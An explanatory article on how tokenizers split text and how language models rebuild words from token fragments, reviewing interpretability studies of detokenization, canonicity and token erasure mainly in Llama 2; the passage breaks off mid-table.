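# How tokenization shapes the representation of words and meaning in language models

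## What are tokens, and how does a language model turn them into representations?

Tokenization splits text into units, called tokens, before a language model processes it. A language model is a neural network that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict how a passage continues. It computes on numbers, so it needs a fixed list of tokens to attach numbers to. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a character or a byte (the small unit in which computers store text). Developers fix the tokenizer, which is the procedure and vocabulary used to split text, before training begins. The model receives only the resulting sequence of tokens.

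Tokenizers choose their units by frequency, not by meaning. They keep most common words whole and split rarer ones, often where no dictionary would. Since about 2022, researchers have been examining the internals of trained models to learn how the models reconstruct words from these pieces, and how much of what they learn about meaning depends on where the tokenizer split the words.

Giving every word its own number fails, as Barolo (2026) explains in *From Tokens to Agents*, because new names and terms such as "COVID-19" keep appearing. No finite list covers them all, and a missing word reaches the model as an unknown. Single characters cover everything but make the text much longer, which takes more computation and, as Sennrich, Haddow and Birch pointed out in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015), increases the distance over which the network must carry information.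 Chunks of intermediate size are the compromise, and Barolo puts the usual vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens.

### Byte-pair encoding on four words

Byte-pair encoding (BPE) is the most common way to build such a vocabulary. It began in 1994 as a data compression method, and Sennrich and colleagues later adapted it to machine translation, where rare words were a problem. Of 100 rare words they examined from their German training text, 56 were compounds and 21 were names, which a translator can often handle piece by piece. For example, *Sonnensystem* ("solar system") combines *Sonne* ("sun") and *System*.

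Their toy example has a corpus of four words, "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The algorithm splits each word into characters and adds a marker for the end of the word, here a dot. Then it counts adjacent pairs. If each word occurs once, five pairs tie for most frequent, with two occurrences each (l o, o w, w e, e r, and r with the dot), so the first choice is arbitrary. In the example, the algorithm first joins r and the dot into one new token, then counts again and repeats.

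| Merge | New token | The four words afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| start | | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w e r · / w i d e r · |
| r + · | r· | l o w · / l o w e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| l + o | lo | lo w · / lo w e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| lo + w | low | low · / low e s t · / n e w e r· / w i d e r· |
| e + r· | er· | low · / low e s t · / n e w er· / w i d er· |

By the fourth merge there is no tie left, because e with r· is the only pair that still occurs twice.

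To split a new word into tokens, the tokenizer breaks it into characters and applies the merges in the order it learned them. The word "lower", which is not in the corpus, goes from l o w e r · through lo w e r· to low e r· and ends as two tokens, low and er·, which happen to be its stem and suffix. None of the four merges applies to "newest", so it stays in single letters, even though the corpus contains both "newer" and "lowest". The procedure uses only counts, and its cuts sometimes match stems and suffixes because frequent strings are often meaningful.

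Real tokenizers run the same loop for tens of thousands of merges. Most now start from bytes instead of characters, and they do not merge across spaces, so the same word between spaces always yields the same tokens, as *Broken Tokens?* (2025) notes. The splits can be odd, and *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Llama 2, one of Meta's freely downloadable models, which much of this research uses. Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into _n, ort, he, astern, where the underscore stands for the space before the word. None of these pieces is "north" or "east", and "astern" is an unrelated nautical term. "Hawaii" is two tokens with a capital letter (_Hawai, i) and four without (_ha, w, ai, i). Other models split words differently because their vocabularies come from different text and vary in size. Llama 2 has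 about 32,000 tokens and Llama 3 has about 128,000.

### One string, many cuts

A vocabulary contains short tokens as well as long ones, so many token sequences can usually produce the same string. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (Geh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the word "Tokens" as an example. Llama 2's tokenizer splits it into "Tok" and "ens", but "Tok", "en" and "s" produce the same text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues count 52 ways to split this word and more than 10^267 ways to split their paper's abstract.

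The tokenizer outputs only one of these splits, because it applies its merges in a fixed order. That split is the canonical tokenization, and every other way to split the text into vocabulary tokens is non-canonical. A model learns almost entirely from canonical sequences unless its developers deliberately vary the splits during training.

The canonical cut is a convention of the tokenizer, and the model need not give it the highest probability. It usually does, overwhelmingly so for "Tokens", but Geh and colleagues found exceptions in ordinary English. The tokenizer of Gemma, a Google model, cuts "tongueless" so that it ends in uel and ess. This canonical cut got about 0.474 of the total probability that the model gave to the string, while the more sensible _tongue, less got about 0.518. The model had evidently learned something about the word that the tokenizer's cut does not reflect.

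### A word's path through a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass a sequence of vectors through a stack of similar layers. The capitalized word "Hawaii" is a simple example of the steps because Llama 2 receives it as only two tokens.

Each token has a number in the vocabulary, and the model uses that number to look up the token's embedding, a learned vector, in a table. In the largest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, the table has 50,257 rows of 1,600 numbers each. Training gives similar vectors to tokens that occur in similar surroundings. At this point the vector for "i" is the same in every word that the tokenizer ends with that token, and nothing in it refers to islands.

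The vectors then go through the layers, 32 of them in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The vector that the model holds at one token position after a given layer is a hidden state (many papers speak of the residual stream). A layer does two things to it, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write as two additions. With h for the incoming states, and leaving out a rescaling step:

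h′ = h + Attn(h)

h_next = h′ + MLP(h′)

Attn stands for the attention heads, which copy information between positions. Each head computes a query, a key and a value vector from every state. At the position of i, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position it may read, divides by a constant, and converts the results into positive weights that sum to one. It then multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results, and uses a final linear map to put the sum into the state at i. A head that gives _Hawai most of the weight has in effect copied information about _Hawai into the position of i.

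Unlike attention, the MLP processes each position separately. It expands the position's vector, applies a nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original size. An MLP can therefore respond to _Hawai and i together only after an attention head has moved information from one token's position to the other's. It can then respond to the combination by adding whatever training has associated with it. Researchers call the whole process, from separate tokens to a representation of the word, detokenization.

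After the last layer, the model compares the final hidden state with one vector for each token in the vocabulary. This step, called unembedding, gives every token a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. This happens at every position, not just at the end of the text. To generate more than one token, the software appends the chosen token and runs the model again. Each hidden state therefore has two conflicting roles, since it starts as a vector for the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one.

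Models of this kind read from left to right. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains that a causal mask lets each position read from itself and earlier positions, but never from later ones. The state at _Hawai is therefore the same in every layer whether the next token is i or a full stop. Of a word's positions, only the last has access to the whole word. For "northeastern", that is the position of astern; at _n, the word could still be any that the tokenizer begins with that token.

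The same holds for names. Feucht and colleagues point out that a model cannot connect "Space" with Seattle before it reaches "Needle", since the text might continue with the Space Station or *Space Jam*. Earlier research had found facts about the Space Needle concentrated at "le", the last token of the name. A model can't be certain of a name before it is complete, but it can make a good guess sooner. For example, after "The", "E" and "iff", few continuations other than the Eiffel Tower are likely. The complete word is first available at its last token, but the model can also use it at later positions.

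### Tools for reading a hidden state

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can interpret by eye, so most of the evidence about tokens and words comes from a few indirect methods.

A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that researchers train to recover a particular fact from hidden states, such as which token came just before the current one. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the fact is available in the state. However, some of the success may come from what the probe itself learned in training. A standard check, which Barez and colleagues recommend, is to train the same kind of probe on random labels and compare its performance with that of the probe trained on the real ones.

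The logit lens, which needs no training, applies a model's unembedding step to its middle layers instead of the last one. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. It lists the vocabulary tokens whose vectors best match the hidden state, and in GPT-2 a reasonable guess at the next token often appeared about halfway through the layers. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) compared hidden states with the input embeddings instead, to identify the current word rather than the next token. A nonsensical list does not prove that the information is missing, because the middle layers may store it in a format that does not match the vocabulary's vectors. The lens also cannot return a word that is split into several tokens, because it lists only single tokens. Llama 2 has no token for "northeastern", for example, so the word could never appear on the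 list.

*Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that can return words of any length. The researcher takes a hidden state from one run, inserts it at a chosen position in an unrelated prompt and lets the model continue. Kaplan and colleagues used the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the state from a word's last token in place of X. If the model writes out the full word, the word was recoverable from that single vector. The method also works on names. At the last token of "Alexander the Great", Ghandeharioun and colleagues got descriptions of Great Britain from early layers, then of the Great Depression, and only later of Alexander.

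The inserted vector is the only information from the original text that reaches the new prompt. But the layers after the insertion may add information, so the output may include things the vector didn't contain. A failure is even weaker evidence about what the vector contains, because inserting it in an unfamiliar place can disrupt the computation.

Activation patching tests causes by overwriting some activations in one run with saved ones from a run on a different input, and observing how the output changes (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). In *PatchLens*, Lincroft and colleagues used a prompt about the city of the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". When they copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the answer changed to "Paris",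 so that one state was enough to carry the answer in this context. The logit lens had ranked "France" first and "Paris" only third for the same state. A patch that changes nothing is harder to interpret, because models often store the same information in several places.

A probe can read information from a model's hidden state even when the model doesn't use that information. In one test condition in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer picked the correct answer in 73.9 percent of the trials that the model had answered wrongly, 37 times the rate of chance. This matters for most claims about what models "know" of their tokens. A successful probe for the letters or tokens inside a word shows that they can be recovered from the hidden state, but it takes an intervention to find out whether they affect what the model writes.

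### The puzzle

Meaning attaches mostly to words, and sometimes to phrases. Feucht and colleagues observe that nobody could predict the meaning of "patrolling" from "pat" and "rolling", or of "break a leg" from "break" and "leg", so a model has to store such combinations somehow. Tokenization doesn't help with this, because the embedding of "he", one of the four pieces of "northeastern", reflects all the unrelated words in which the tokenizer left those two letters as a separate token.

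Language models mostly handle the meaning of uncommon words, even when the tokenizer splits them in odd places. These splits have few visible effects on performance unless a test deliberately targets the weakness. Models have had more trouble with letters, and until recently, as Barolo recalls, they could not count the r's in "strawberry". Sennrich and colleagues noted in a 2015 footnote that their translation networks still worked when words were split more finely than meaning required, but they did not explain how.

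## How do early layers turn fragments into a word?

The term detokenization dates from 2022, when researchers found neurons in the early layers of language models that responded to the last token of a split word, such as the "ing" of "Trending". (A neuron is one entry of the expanded vector inside an MLP.) In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found many neurons that respond to two-word compounds such as "social security" but not to either word in other contexts. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed that language models process text in four stages, starting with detokenization. They deleted single layers from GPT-2 and from Pythia, a family of open research models. The models could do without most of the middle layers, but deleting the first layer was catastrophic. Early attention heads also focused more on the five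 preceding tokens than later heads did.

Both findings fit the idea but are only weak evidence for it. Lad and colleagues themselves regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding table. In Pythia, that layer's MLP receives only the current token, so it can't combine tokens.

### Reading the word from its last token

Kaplan and colleagues first tested whether hidden states differ between words and nonwords. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2's tokenizer splits into two, three or four tokens. To make nonwords, they shuffled tokens between words but kept each one in a plausible position, so "ing", for example, stayed at the end. At each layer, they classified the last token's hidden state as word or nonword based on its four nearest neighbors among labeled examples.

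In the first layers, the classifier did little better than chance. Its accuracy climbed between layers 2 and 6 and peaked at 89 percent at layer 13 of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Three other models (Llama 3, Mistral and Yi) gave similar curves. Most of the classifier's mistakes were reasonable. For example, it rejected "Unitarianism", a real but rare word, and accepted the nonwords "nonwith" and "quadruropic".

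A model might produce this result just by registering which tokens often occur together. To test this, Kaplan and colleagues repeated the experiment on the second-to-last token of longer words, which occurs with its neighbors just as often. Accuracy reached only 61 percent. This control is weaker than it looks, because the causal mask keeps the final token from influencing the model's state at the second-to-last token. A detector of familiar sequences would also do worse there, with less of the sequence available. The comparison does show that the distinction mostly appears once the word is complete.

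It is harder to show that the state identifies the particular word. Kaplan and colleagues could test this directly for words that are single tokens in Llama 2. They split these words at random into two to five tokens (such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts"), gave the model the 100 preceding tokens as context, and checked whether the state at the last token was closer to the embedding of the whole word than to any other embedding in the vocabulary. They did the same with typos. The model receives "develoment" as "de", "vel" and "oment", and they counted the result as correct if the nearest embedding was that of "development", a token the model had not received.

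For words without a token of their own, they used Patchscopes and had the model repeat the word.

| What Llama 2 received | Readout | Success at the best layer | Success in at least one layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-token word, cut artificially | Nearest embedding | over 80% (layer 15) | 93.2% |
| Single-token word with a typo | Nearest embedding | about 40% (around layer 15) | 66% |
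| Word with no token of its own | Patchscopes | 64% (layers 5–7) | 77.4% |

Context contributes little to this, since the rates were only slightly lower when the model received the words alone. Recovery does not need large fragments either. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) attributes models' tolerance of text cut into single characters to the same kind of process. Feucht and colleagues found that the identities of the word's tokens become hard to read at the same last position, an effect they call token erasure.

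Differences between the readouts probably explain why models seem, in the table, to assemble rare words sooner than common ones. The nearest-embedding test succeeds only when the state already resembles the word's embedding. Patchscopes may succeed with a half-finished word, because the layers of the new run can complete it.

Patchscopes did not recover the remaining 22.6 percent of multi-token words from any layer. Kaplan and colleagues take this as a hint that the words are missing from the model's "inner lexicon", their name for its implicit vocabulary. The share that is actually missing may be smaller, because a hidden state can fail to produce its word in an unfamiliar prompt for other reasons. Patchscopes recovered more of the words from Llama 3 and Yi than from Llama 2.

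### Attention carries, the MLP combines

Kaplan and colleagues measured attention weights in 5,571 two-token words from Wikipedia text to see when attention brings information from the first token to the last. In layers 1 and 2, counting from zero, the last token gave its predecessor significantly more weight than a single-token word gives to the token before it. In layers 3 to 17, it gave less. This suggests that the model transfers the information early and makes little use of the first token afterward. But a large attention weight shows only that a head reads from a position, and the information it copies may not affect later layers.

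Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, tested for effects with activation patching. Like Kaplan's group, they artificially cut words that the tokenizer keeps whole, which gave them a reference for success: the state that the same model computes for the intact word. They call their measure canonicity and define it as

canonicity = cos(h_split, h_whole)

h_split is the hidden state at the last token of the split word, and h_whole is the hidden state for the same word given as one token. The cosine is 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and near 0 when they are unrelated. Both vectors come from the second-to-last layer, because the final layer reshapes the state to predict the next token.

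Busigin and Pinter also compared predictions, to test whether a high score has any bearing on what the model writes. The model's most likely next token was the same as for the intact word 78 percent of the time in the fifth of splits with the highest canonicity, and 24 percent of the time in the lowest fifth.

Surprisingly, splitting a word where a grammarian would can fail even when another split works. When "advanced" arrives alone as ad and vanced, Llama 2 continues much as it does after the intact word, with "technology" among its top predictions. When it arrives as advance and d, the model predicts "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the d as the start of "draft" or "diet". Similarly, "shown" works as sh and own (canonicity 0.96) but fails as show and n (0.29).

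#### Pairs that share a token

The main experiments use pairs of split words in which one word has high canonicity, the other has low canonicity, and the two share a token. "Poor" and "error" share their last token:

- po + or gives canonicity 0.91
- err + or gives canonicity 0.48

At the position of "or", both runs start from the same embedding. If one run arrives at its word and the other doesn't, the difference must come from the earlier token, and only attention can bring that in. "Folder" and "food" share their first token instead:

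- fo + lder gives canonicity 0.94
- fo + od gives canonicity 0.51

In this pair, the earlier position contains the same information in both runs, so any difference must come from the last token and how the model processes it.

Busigin and Pinter copied the output of one component at the last position from the successful run into the failed one, let the failed run finish, and measured how close it had come to the successful run's word. After a patch from "poor" into "error", for example, they checked whether the late state resembled that of "poor". They report the share of the gap that the patch closed:

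gap closed = (patched − unpatched) / (successful − unpatched)

Each term is a similarity to the intact form of the successful word. For the 6,409 pairs with a shared last token, patching the attention output of Layer 1 raised the average similarity from 0.44 to 0.69. The successful splits scored 0.91, so the patch closed 53 percent of the gap, more than patching any other single component at any layer. (Busigin and Pinter also count from zero, so Layer 1 is the model's second layer.) Patches before Layer 1 had no effect, so the last position had apparently received nothing useful from the earlier token by then.

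The 6,254 pairs with a shared first token gave the opposite result. Patching Layer 1 attention closed 1 percent of the gap, while patching the MLP output of the same layer closed 53 percent. The attention outputs were nearly identical within these pairs, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95, so patching them changed little.

Attention copies information between neighbors in any text, so the effect might not have been specific to words. To check, Busigin and Pinter ran the same patch on ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the tokens are separate words. On a measure that suits both cases, the patch closed 6.2 percent of the gap for these sequences and 50.8 percent for split words. The attention patch also changed the model's predictions, raising agreement with the intact word's most likely next token from 3.5 to 27.6 percent. Agreement was 3.9 percent when the patch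 used an attention output from an unrelated word.

Either patch closes about half of the gap, so a single component in a single layer accounts for much of it. But successful splits agreed with the intact word about 60 percent of the time, compared with 27.6 percent after the patch.

#### Three heads and a weak signal

Most of the attention effect comes from three of the 32 heads in Layer 1. Patching head 27 alone closed 17 percent of the gap, and patching heads 24 and 28 together closed 7 percent. Patching all three at once closed 39 percent, well above the 24 percent from adding the two results, so the heads reinforce one another. The effect came from the value vectors, which hold the content a head copies. Changing where the heads read from made almost no difference.

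The output of these heads points only slightly towards the embedding of the intact word, with an average cosine of 0.053 against −0.01 for the other heads. Head 27 writes practically the same vector for two words that share a first token. So in both "folder" and "food", the last position receives little more than the information that the previous token was "fo", and the MLP has to combine this with "lder" or "od".

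Removing the Layer 1 MLP's output at the last position lowered average canonicity from 0.95 to 0.78. Removing the Layer 0 MLP's output lowered it by a similar amount, but removing any single MLP output beyond Layer 3 left it above 0.93.

If the early layers settle the outcome, their states should predict it. Busigin and Pinter subtracted the average Layer 2 state of failed splits from that of successful ones and used the difference as a probe. Given held-out pairs of one successful and one failed split, the probe ranked 94 percent correctly for isolated words, and 97 percent when it was fitted on words in sentences. With random labels, it did no better than chance. The task was easier than it would be in practice, though, because they excluded the middle 60 percent of splits, where success and failure are hardest to separate.

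### Longer words and different models

Words of three or more tokens need more layers than two-token words, but the number of layers doesn't grow in proportion to length. Busigin and Pinter studied pairs such as "anticipation" (ant, ic, ipa, tion) and "participation" (part, ic, ipa, tion), which differ only in their first token. They patched the full hidden state at the last position, layer by layer, to find where it held enough information to restore the word. In Llama 2, patching closed 80 percent of the gap by Layer 2 for a two-token word and by Layer 6 for a six-token word. Going from two tokens to three added about three layers, and each further token added less than one.

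Distance from the last position matters too. Three-token words reached the threshold at Layer 3 when they differed in the middle token and at Layer 5 when they differed in the first.

The tokens in between relay information. In "participation", the position of "ic" can pick up information about "part" and pass it to later positions. To demonstrate this, Busigin and Pinter replaced the states at the intermediate positions in the successful run with those from the failed run. The tokens at those positions were the same in both words, so only information passed on from the first token could differ. Each position mattered during a window of two or three layers, and the window moved about one layer deeper with each position. Replacing all the intermediate states together reduced canonicity by up to 9 percent in three-token words and 21 percent in five-token words. In the longer words, the combined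 loss was 1.4 to 1.6 times the sum of the losses from replacing each position's states separately, so when one position fails to pass on the information, the others partly compensate.

In all twelve models tested, from eight families, attention carried the information and the MLP combined it. The number of layers involved varied considerably, and of the properties that Busigin and Pinter compared, only the way a model represents token positions was associated with this variation. GPT-2 and other older models add a separate learned vector for each position in the text (learned absolute encoding). Llama and many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between two tokens. BLOOM uses ALiBi, which lowers the attention score in proportion to that distance.

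The table gives the first layer, counting from zero, at which patching the state at the last position closed at least 80 percent of the gap.

| Model | Position encoding | Layers in model | 2-token words | 3-token words | 4-token words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-J 6B | Rotary | 28 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Rotary | 32 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Rotary | 26 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Pythia 6.9B | Rotary | 32 | 3 | 5 | 6 |
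| BLOOM 7B | ALiBi | 30 | 5 | 10 | 17 |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | Learned absolute | 24 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-2 XL | Learned absolute | 48 | 7 | 14 | 17 |
| OPT 6.7B | Learned absolute | 32 | 10 | 13 | 14 |

Busigin and Pinter report that models with rotary position encoding take 1 to 5 layers to turn fragments into a word, while models with learned absolute positions take 5 to 10. For two-token words, the rotary models need only 1 to 3. GPT-J and GPT-Neo share a tokenizer and a training corpus, yet the number of layers they need for two-token words differs by four. They also differ in size, however, and comparing twelve existing models can't isolate the cause as training a pair that differed only in position encoding could. Busigin and Pinter hypothesize that a rotary head can pick out the previous token directly, whereas a model with absolute positions first has to work out which token is the previous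 one, but they say this is untested.

#### What GPT-2's weights contain

In *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) studied how the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, combines fragments into words. They analyzed only its embeddings and the weights of its first attention layer, without running any text through the model.

The input at position i is the token's embedding e_i plus a position vector p_i, divided by a scaling factor σ_i. A head scores an earlier position j by multiplying the two inputs through a matrix W, which merges the head's query and key weights, and adding a term that depends only on position j. Multiplying out the sums splits the score into six parts. One of them involves no positions at all, only the two tokens:

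token affinity = e_i W e_jᵀ / (σ_i σ_j)

Kamoda and colleagues computed this number for a current token paired with every token in the vocabulary. For iens, head 7 gives its highest score to _sap and its second highest to Al, which complete "sapiens" and "Aliens". For _Jackson, its top scores go to Peter, Jesse and Michael. They then measured how well the scores matched the frequency of token pairs in web text, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation. Head 7 averaged 0.88, the highest of the twelve heads, and the lowest was 0.29. Head 1 instead gives higher scores to repetitions of the current token.

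The parts of the score that depend on position favor nearby tokens in general. Together, the weights direct attention to nearby tokens that are likely to pair with the current one. GPT-2 learned this preference for nearby tokens in training, since its design doesn't build one in.

The analysis covers where attention goes, but not what a head copies or what the MLP does with it. Single-token words also have close neighbors but don't need assembling, so something must turn the mechanism off for them. Kamoda and colleagues point out this problem but have not found what does it. The first layer also doesn't get very far by itself, at least in larger versions of GPT-2. Busigin and Pinter found that in the 36-layer and 48-layer models, the full state after Layer 1 closed just 2.3 percent of the gap, so the affinities are probably the start of a longer process.

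### Does the MLP look the word up or compute it?

The MLP could produce a representation of "folder" in two ways. The right combination of tokens could trigger it to retrieve a representation stored during training, or it could compute the representation from its inputs. The difference matters for words that were rare or absent in training, because the model may have no stored representation of them to retrieve.

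The retrieval account builds on a common way of reading the MLP's arithmetic. As set out in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), and leaving out constant terms, an MLP's output is

MLP(x) = Σ φ(x · k_i) v_i

Each neuron has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The MLP compares each key with the incoming state x, and the function φ turns the result into a weight. The MLP then adds up the value vectors of all the neurons, multiplied by their weights. A neuron whose key matches "fo followed by lder" could therefore add a vector for "folder".

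Kaplan and colleagues use timing as evidence for retrieval. They applied the logit lens to the output of each MLP and often found the whole word there a few layers before it appeared in the hidden state. In their introduction, they say this happens for 85 percent of words. In their detailed experiment, which used misspelled words, the MLP output matched the word in at least one layer in 70 percent of cases.

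To test whether those outputs matter, they also split words such as "eating" into "eat" and "ing" and deleted the MLP outputs at "ing" that already matched the whole word, in about 5 percent of layers. The word could then be read from the hidden state 18 percent of the time, down from 85 percent, while deleting the same number of random outputs had little effect. Some of that drop is built into the method, because they chose which outputs to delete by their resemblance to the word's embedding and measured success by the same resemblance.

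Their other test avoids this circularity by asking for the capitals of countries, with each country's name split in two. Llama 2 answered 88 percent correctly. With random MLP outputs removed, it answered 74 percent correctly, and with the outputs that matched the country's name removed, 41 percent. The gap between 74 and 41 percent is good evidence that the model uses the matching outputs, but not that the word was stored. If an MLP computed a vector for the country from its two tokens, its output would look the same through the logit lens, and removing it would lower accuracy just as much.

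Busigin and Pinter argue that early layers compute a word from its fragments. They multiplied the output of the Layer 1 MLP at the last position by a factor α between 0 and 4. Canonicity rose smoothly from 0.78 at α = 0 to 0.95 at α = 1 and then declined. They found no threshold or step and conclude that this rules out discrete retrieval.

That conclusion is too strong for the experiment, because the factor α scales the MLP's output. If the MLP were a perfect lookup table that returned a stored vector v for "folder", the state would be h + αv. This state would turn gradually towards v as α grew, so the later layers would receive a gradually changing input, and we would expect a smooth curve from a lookup table too. A test for a threshold would need to vary the MLP's input, for example by fading in the signal from the three attention heads, and check whether the output changed gradually or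 jumped.

The two sides are also closer than they appear, since neither group argues for a table with one entry per word. The key-value formula is continuous, so a key that matches only partly can still contribute part of its value. Kaplan's group call their lexicon "soft" because it combines several vectors to form a word and may store a word in more than one layer.

Such a table would not fit well with how the neurons behave. When Gurnee and colleagues checked their compound-word neurons on a much wider range of text, each one responded to many unrelated phrases. One that fires on "prime factors" also fires on "International Coven". But each neuron responds to a different mix of phrases, so by adding up the activations of three that respond to "social security", they could separate that phrase almost perfectly from everything else they observed. This works because only one pair of tokens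 can end at any given position, so a model can represent far more phrases in a layer than it has neurons. The typo results are also hard to explain with a strict table, which would need an entry for "develoment" as de, vel, oment, and for many other random misspellings.

It is still unclear how much of a word's representation is specific to that word and how much follows from its pieces by a general rule. In *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025) tested the simplest rule, addition. They used 3,432 words that six models have as a single token and can also build from two shorter tokens, such as "limit" from "li" and "mit". They ran the two pieces through the model separately, added the resulting vectors, and applied one rotation fitted on other words. Then they checked whether the nearest whole-word vector was the one for the original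 word.

In Gemma 2 and Aya Expanse, this worked well at nearly every depth. In Falcon and Qwen 2.5, it worked in the early layers but less well in later ones. In Llama 3 and 3.1, it worked moderately well for the embeddings and almost not at all in the layers after them. The Llama results improved when Peng and colleagues let the model process both pieces together. They suggest that Llama may rely more on memorization. Another possible explanation is that, when both pieces are in the same run, the state at the second piece already contains the assembled word. In that case, adding the first piece's state need not reveal how the word was assembled.

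Addition worked better for words with meaningful parts, such as "hotpot", than for simple roots, as one would expect if a word's pieces supply some of its meaning and the model has to store the rest. If so, how early layers form a word may depend on the word as well as the model.

The experiments on the MLP also disagree about depth. Busigin and Pinter could remove any single MLP output beyond Layer 3 with almost no effect on canonicity. Kaplan and colleagues argue that the MLPs only begin to supply whole words around layers 3 and 4, and in their experiments deleting one or two well-chosen outputs does serious harm. Both groups used Llama 2 7B and words cut into two tokens, but they measured different things. Busigin and Pinter measured the state near the end of the network, averaged over many kinds of word, while Kaplan and colleagues measured the middle layers and the answers to a factual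 question. Early layers may identify the word, and somewhat later ones may add what the model associates with it, such as a country's capital, but neither study tests this directly.

### Words that have no token of their own

The largest gap in the causal evidence comes from the definition of canonicity. The definition requires the intact word as a reference, so Busigin and Pinter could study only words that the tokenizer normally leaves whole, such as "folder" and "poor". Models rarely have to assemble these from pieces, unlike rare words, technical terms and most names, which have no single token to serve as a reference. Busigin and Pinter say they don't know whether the same mechanism handles these multi-token words.

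A model that learned to combine tokens to handle rare words could well apply the same procedure to a common word that has been artificially split, since it has little other use for that procedure. But common words have had their own embeddings throughout training, and the model has processed them as single units an enormous number of times. Splitting a common word may therefore still lead the model to a representation that already exists, while a rare word like "Unitarianism" may have no comparable representation.

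Canonicity could also rate a success as a partial failure, because a split word's state might point in a different direction from the intact word's and still support sensible predictions. The patching experiments cover only English, and the newest model tested is Gemma 2, from 2024.

In *Defragmenting Language Models*, Mehta, Subramani and colleagues (2026) study naturally split words in fourteen languages, using newer models, chiefly Qwen3, to find new tokens to add to a vocabulary. They used Patchscopes to look for parts of words as well as whole words, and found that models often build a word from left to right. In their example, the tokenizer splits "Layla" into "L", "ay" and "la". "Lay" can be read at the position of "ay" after the first layer, and "Layla" at the position of "la" by the fifth.

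We would expect this order if intermediate positions act as relays, but the two findings differ. The patching experiments show that an intermediate position passes on information about the first token, whereas Mehta and colleagues can read a joined-up fragment there. Their test is also lenient, because it counts a fragment as found if the model writes it out from any one of the layers. It shows what a state contains, but not which heads or MLPs put it there.

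Combining fragments into words matters even more outside English, because tokenizers split many languages much more finely. Qwen3's tokenizer uses about ten times as many tokens for Odia, an Indian language with its own script, as for the same content in English, although the number of characters is similar. For Hindi, it uses more than four times as many. A word in these languages can easily exceed six tokens, the limit of the patching experiments.

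## Are the original tokens really erased once the word is formed?

As the hidden state at a word's last token comes to represent the whole word, the tokens themselves become hard to read from it. Feucht and colleagues came across this effect, token erasure, while testing whether the state at the last token of a name also encodes the other tokens, such as whether the state at _Wars encodes _Star. They found that both tokens soon become hard to read from that state.

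### Linear probes lose the tokens

Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on the hidden states of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B to predict the current token, the three before it and the one after it. They trained a separate probe for each of these five positions at every layer. Each probe takes one hidden state and scores every token in the vocabulary, and its prediction is correct if the right token gets the highest score. They trained the probes on a random sample of 428,000 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text.

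On unseen text from the Pile, accuracy for the current and previous tokens declined gradually across layers, while accuracy for the next token rose. The main test used prompts about a named subject, such as "Mount Passel is in Antarctica", that the model completed correctly (5,063 for Llama 2 and 5,495 for Llama 3). Accuracy for the current and previous tokens fell sharply within the early layers at the last token of the subject, but not at the other tokens in these prompts. The same pattern appeared at the ends of names and multi-token words in 500 Wikipedia articles, so the short prompts were not the cause.

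The collapse seems to depend on the current token completing a group of tokens. When the subject was a single token, the probes still recovered the preceding token almost every time. At the first and middle tokens of longer names, the drop was much smaller.

Too little training on the tokens found in names would not explain why the probes failed at last tokens, because they should then also have failed at the first and middle tokens of the same names. Feucht and colleagues also counted how often the test sequences occurred in the training sample, and the median was zero for both names and other text. However, each probe learned one linear rule for all kinds of tokens, and they did not train separate probes on the last tokens of words. If completing a word moves the information to a different direction in the state, a rule fitted to ordinary text could miss it.

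### A score for erasure

Feucht and colleagues turned the effect into a score, to find out which sequences of tokens a model treats as units. For a sequence of n tokens that starts at position p and ends at position q, the erasure score is

ψ(p, q) = [δ(q, 0) + Σ w(t, i) · δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

The sum covers every position t from p to q, and at each position the two previous tokens, i = −1 and i = −2. The term δ(t, i) measures how much harder it becomes to read the token at position t + i from the state at position t:

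δ(t, i) = (probability of the correct token at layer 1) − (probability of the correct token at layer 9)

Both probabilities come from the probes. The weight w is +1 if the token the probe has to name lies inside the sequence and −1 if it lies before it. The separate term δ(q, 0) adds the last token's loss of its own identity. Dividing by 1 + 2n, the number of terms, makes sequences of different lengths roughly comparable.

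A two-token word has five terms. The drops in this table are invented for illustration:

| State at | Token to name | Drop | Contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second token | Second token | 0.70 | +0.70 |
| Second token | First token | 0.60 | +0.60 |
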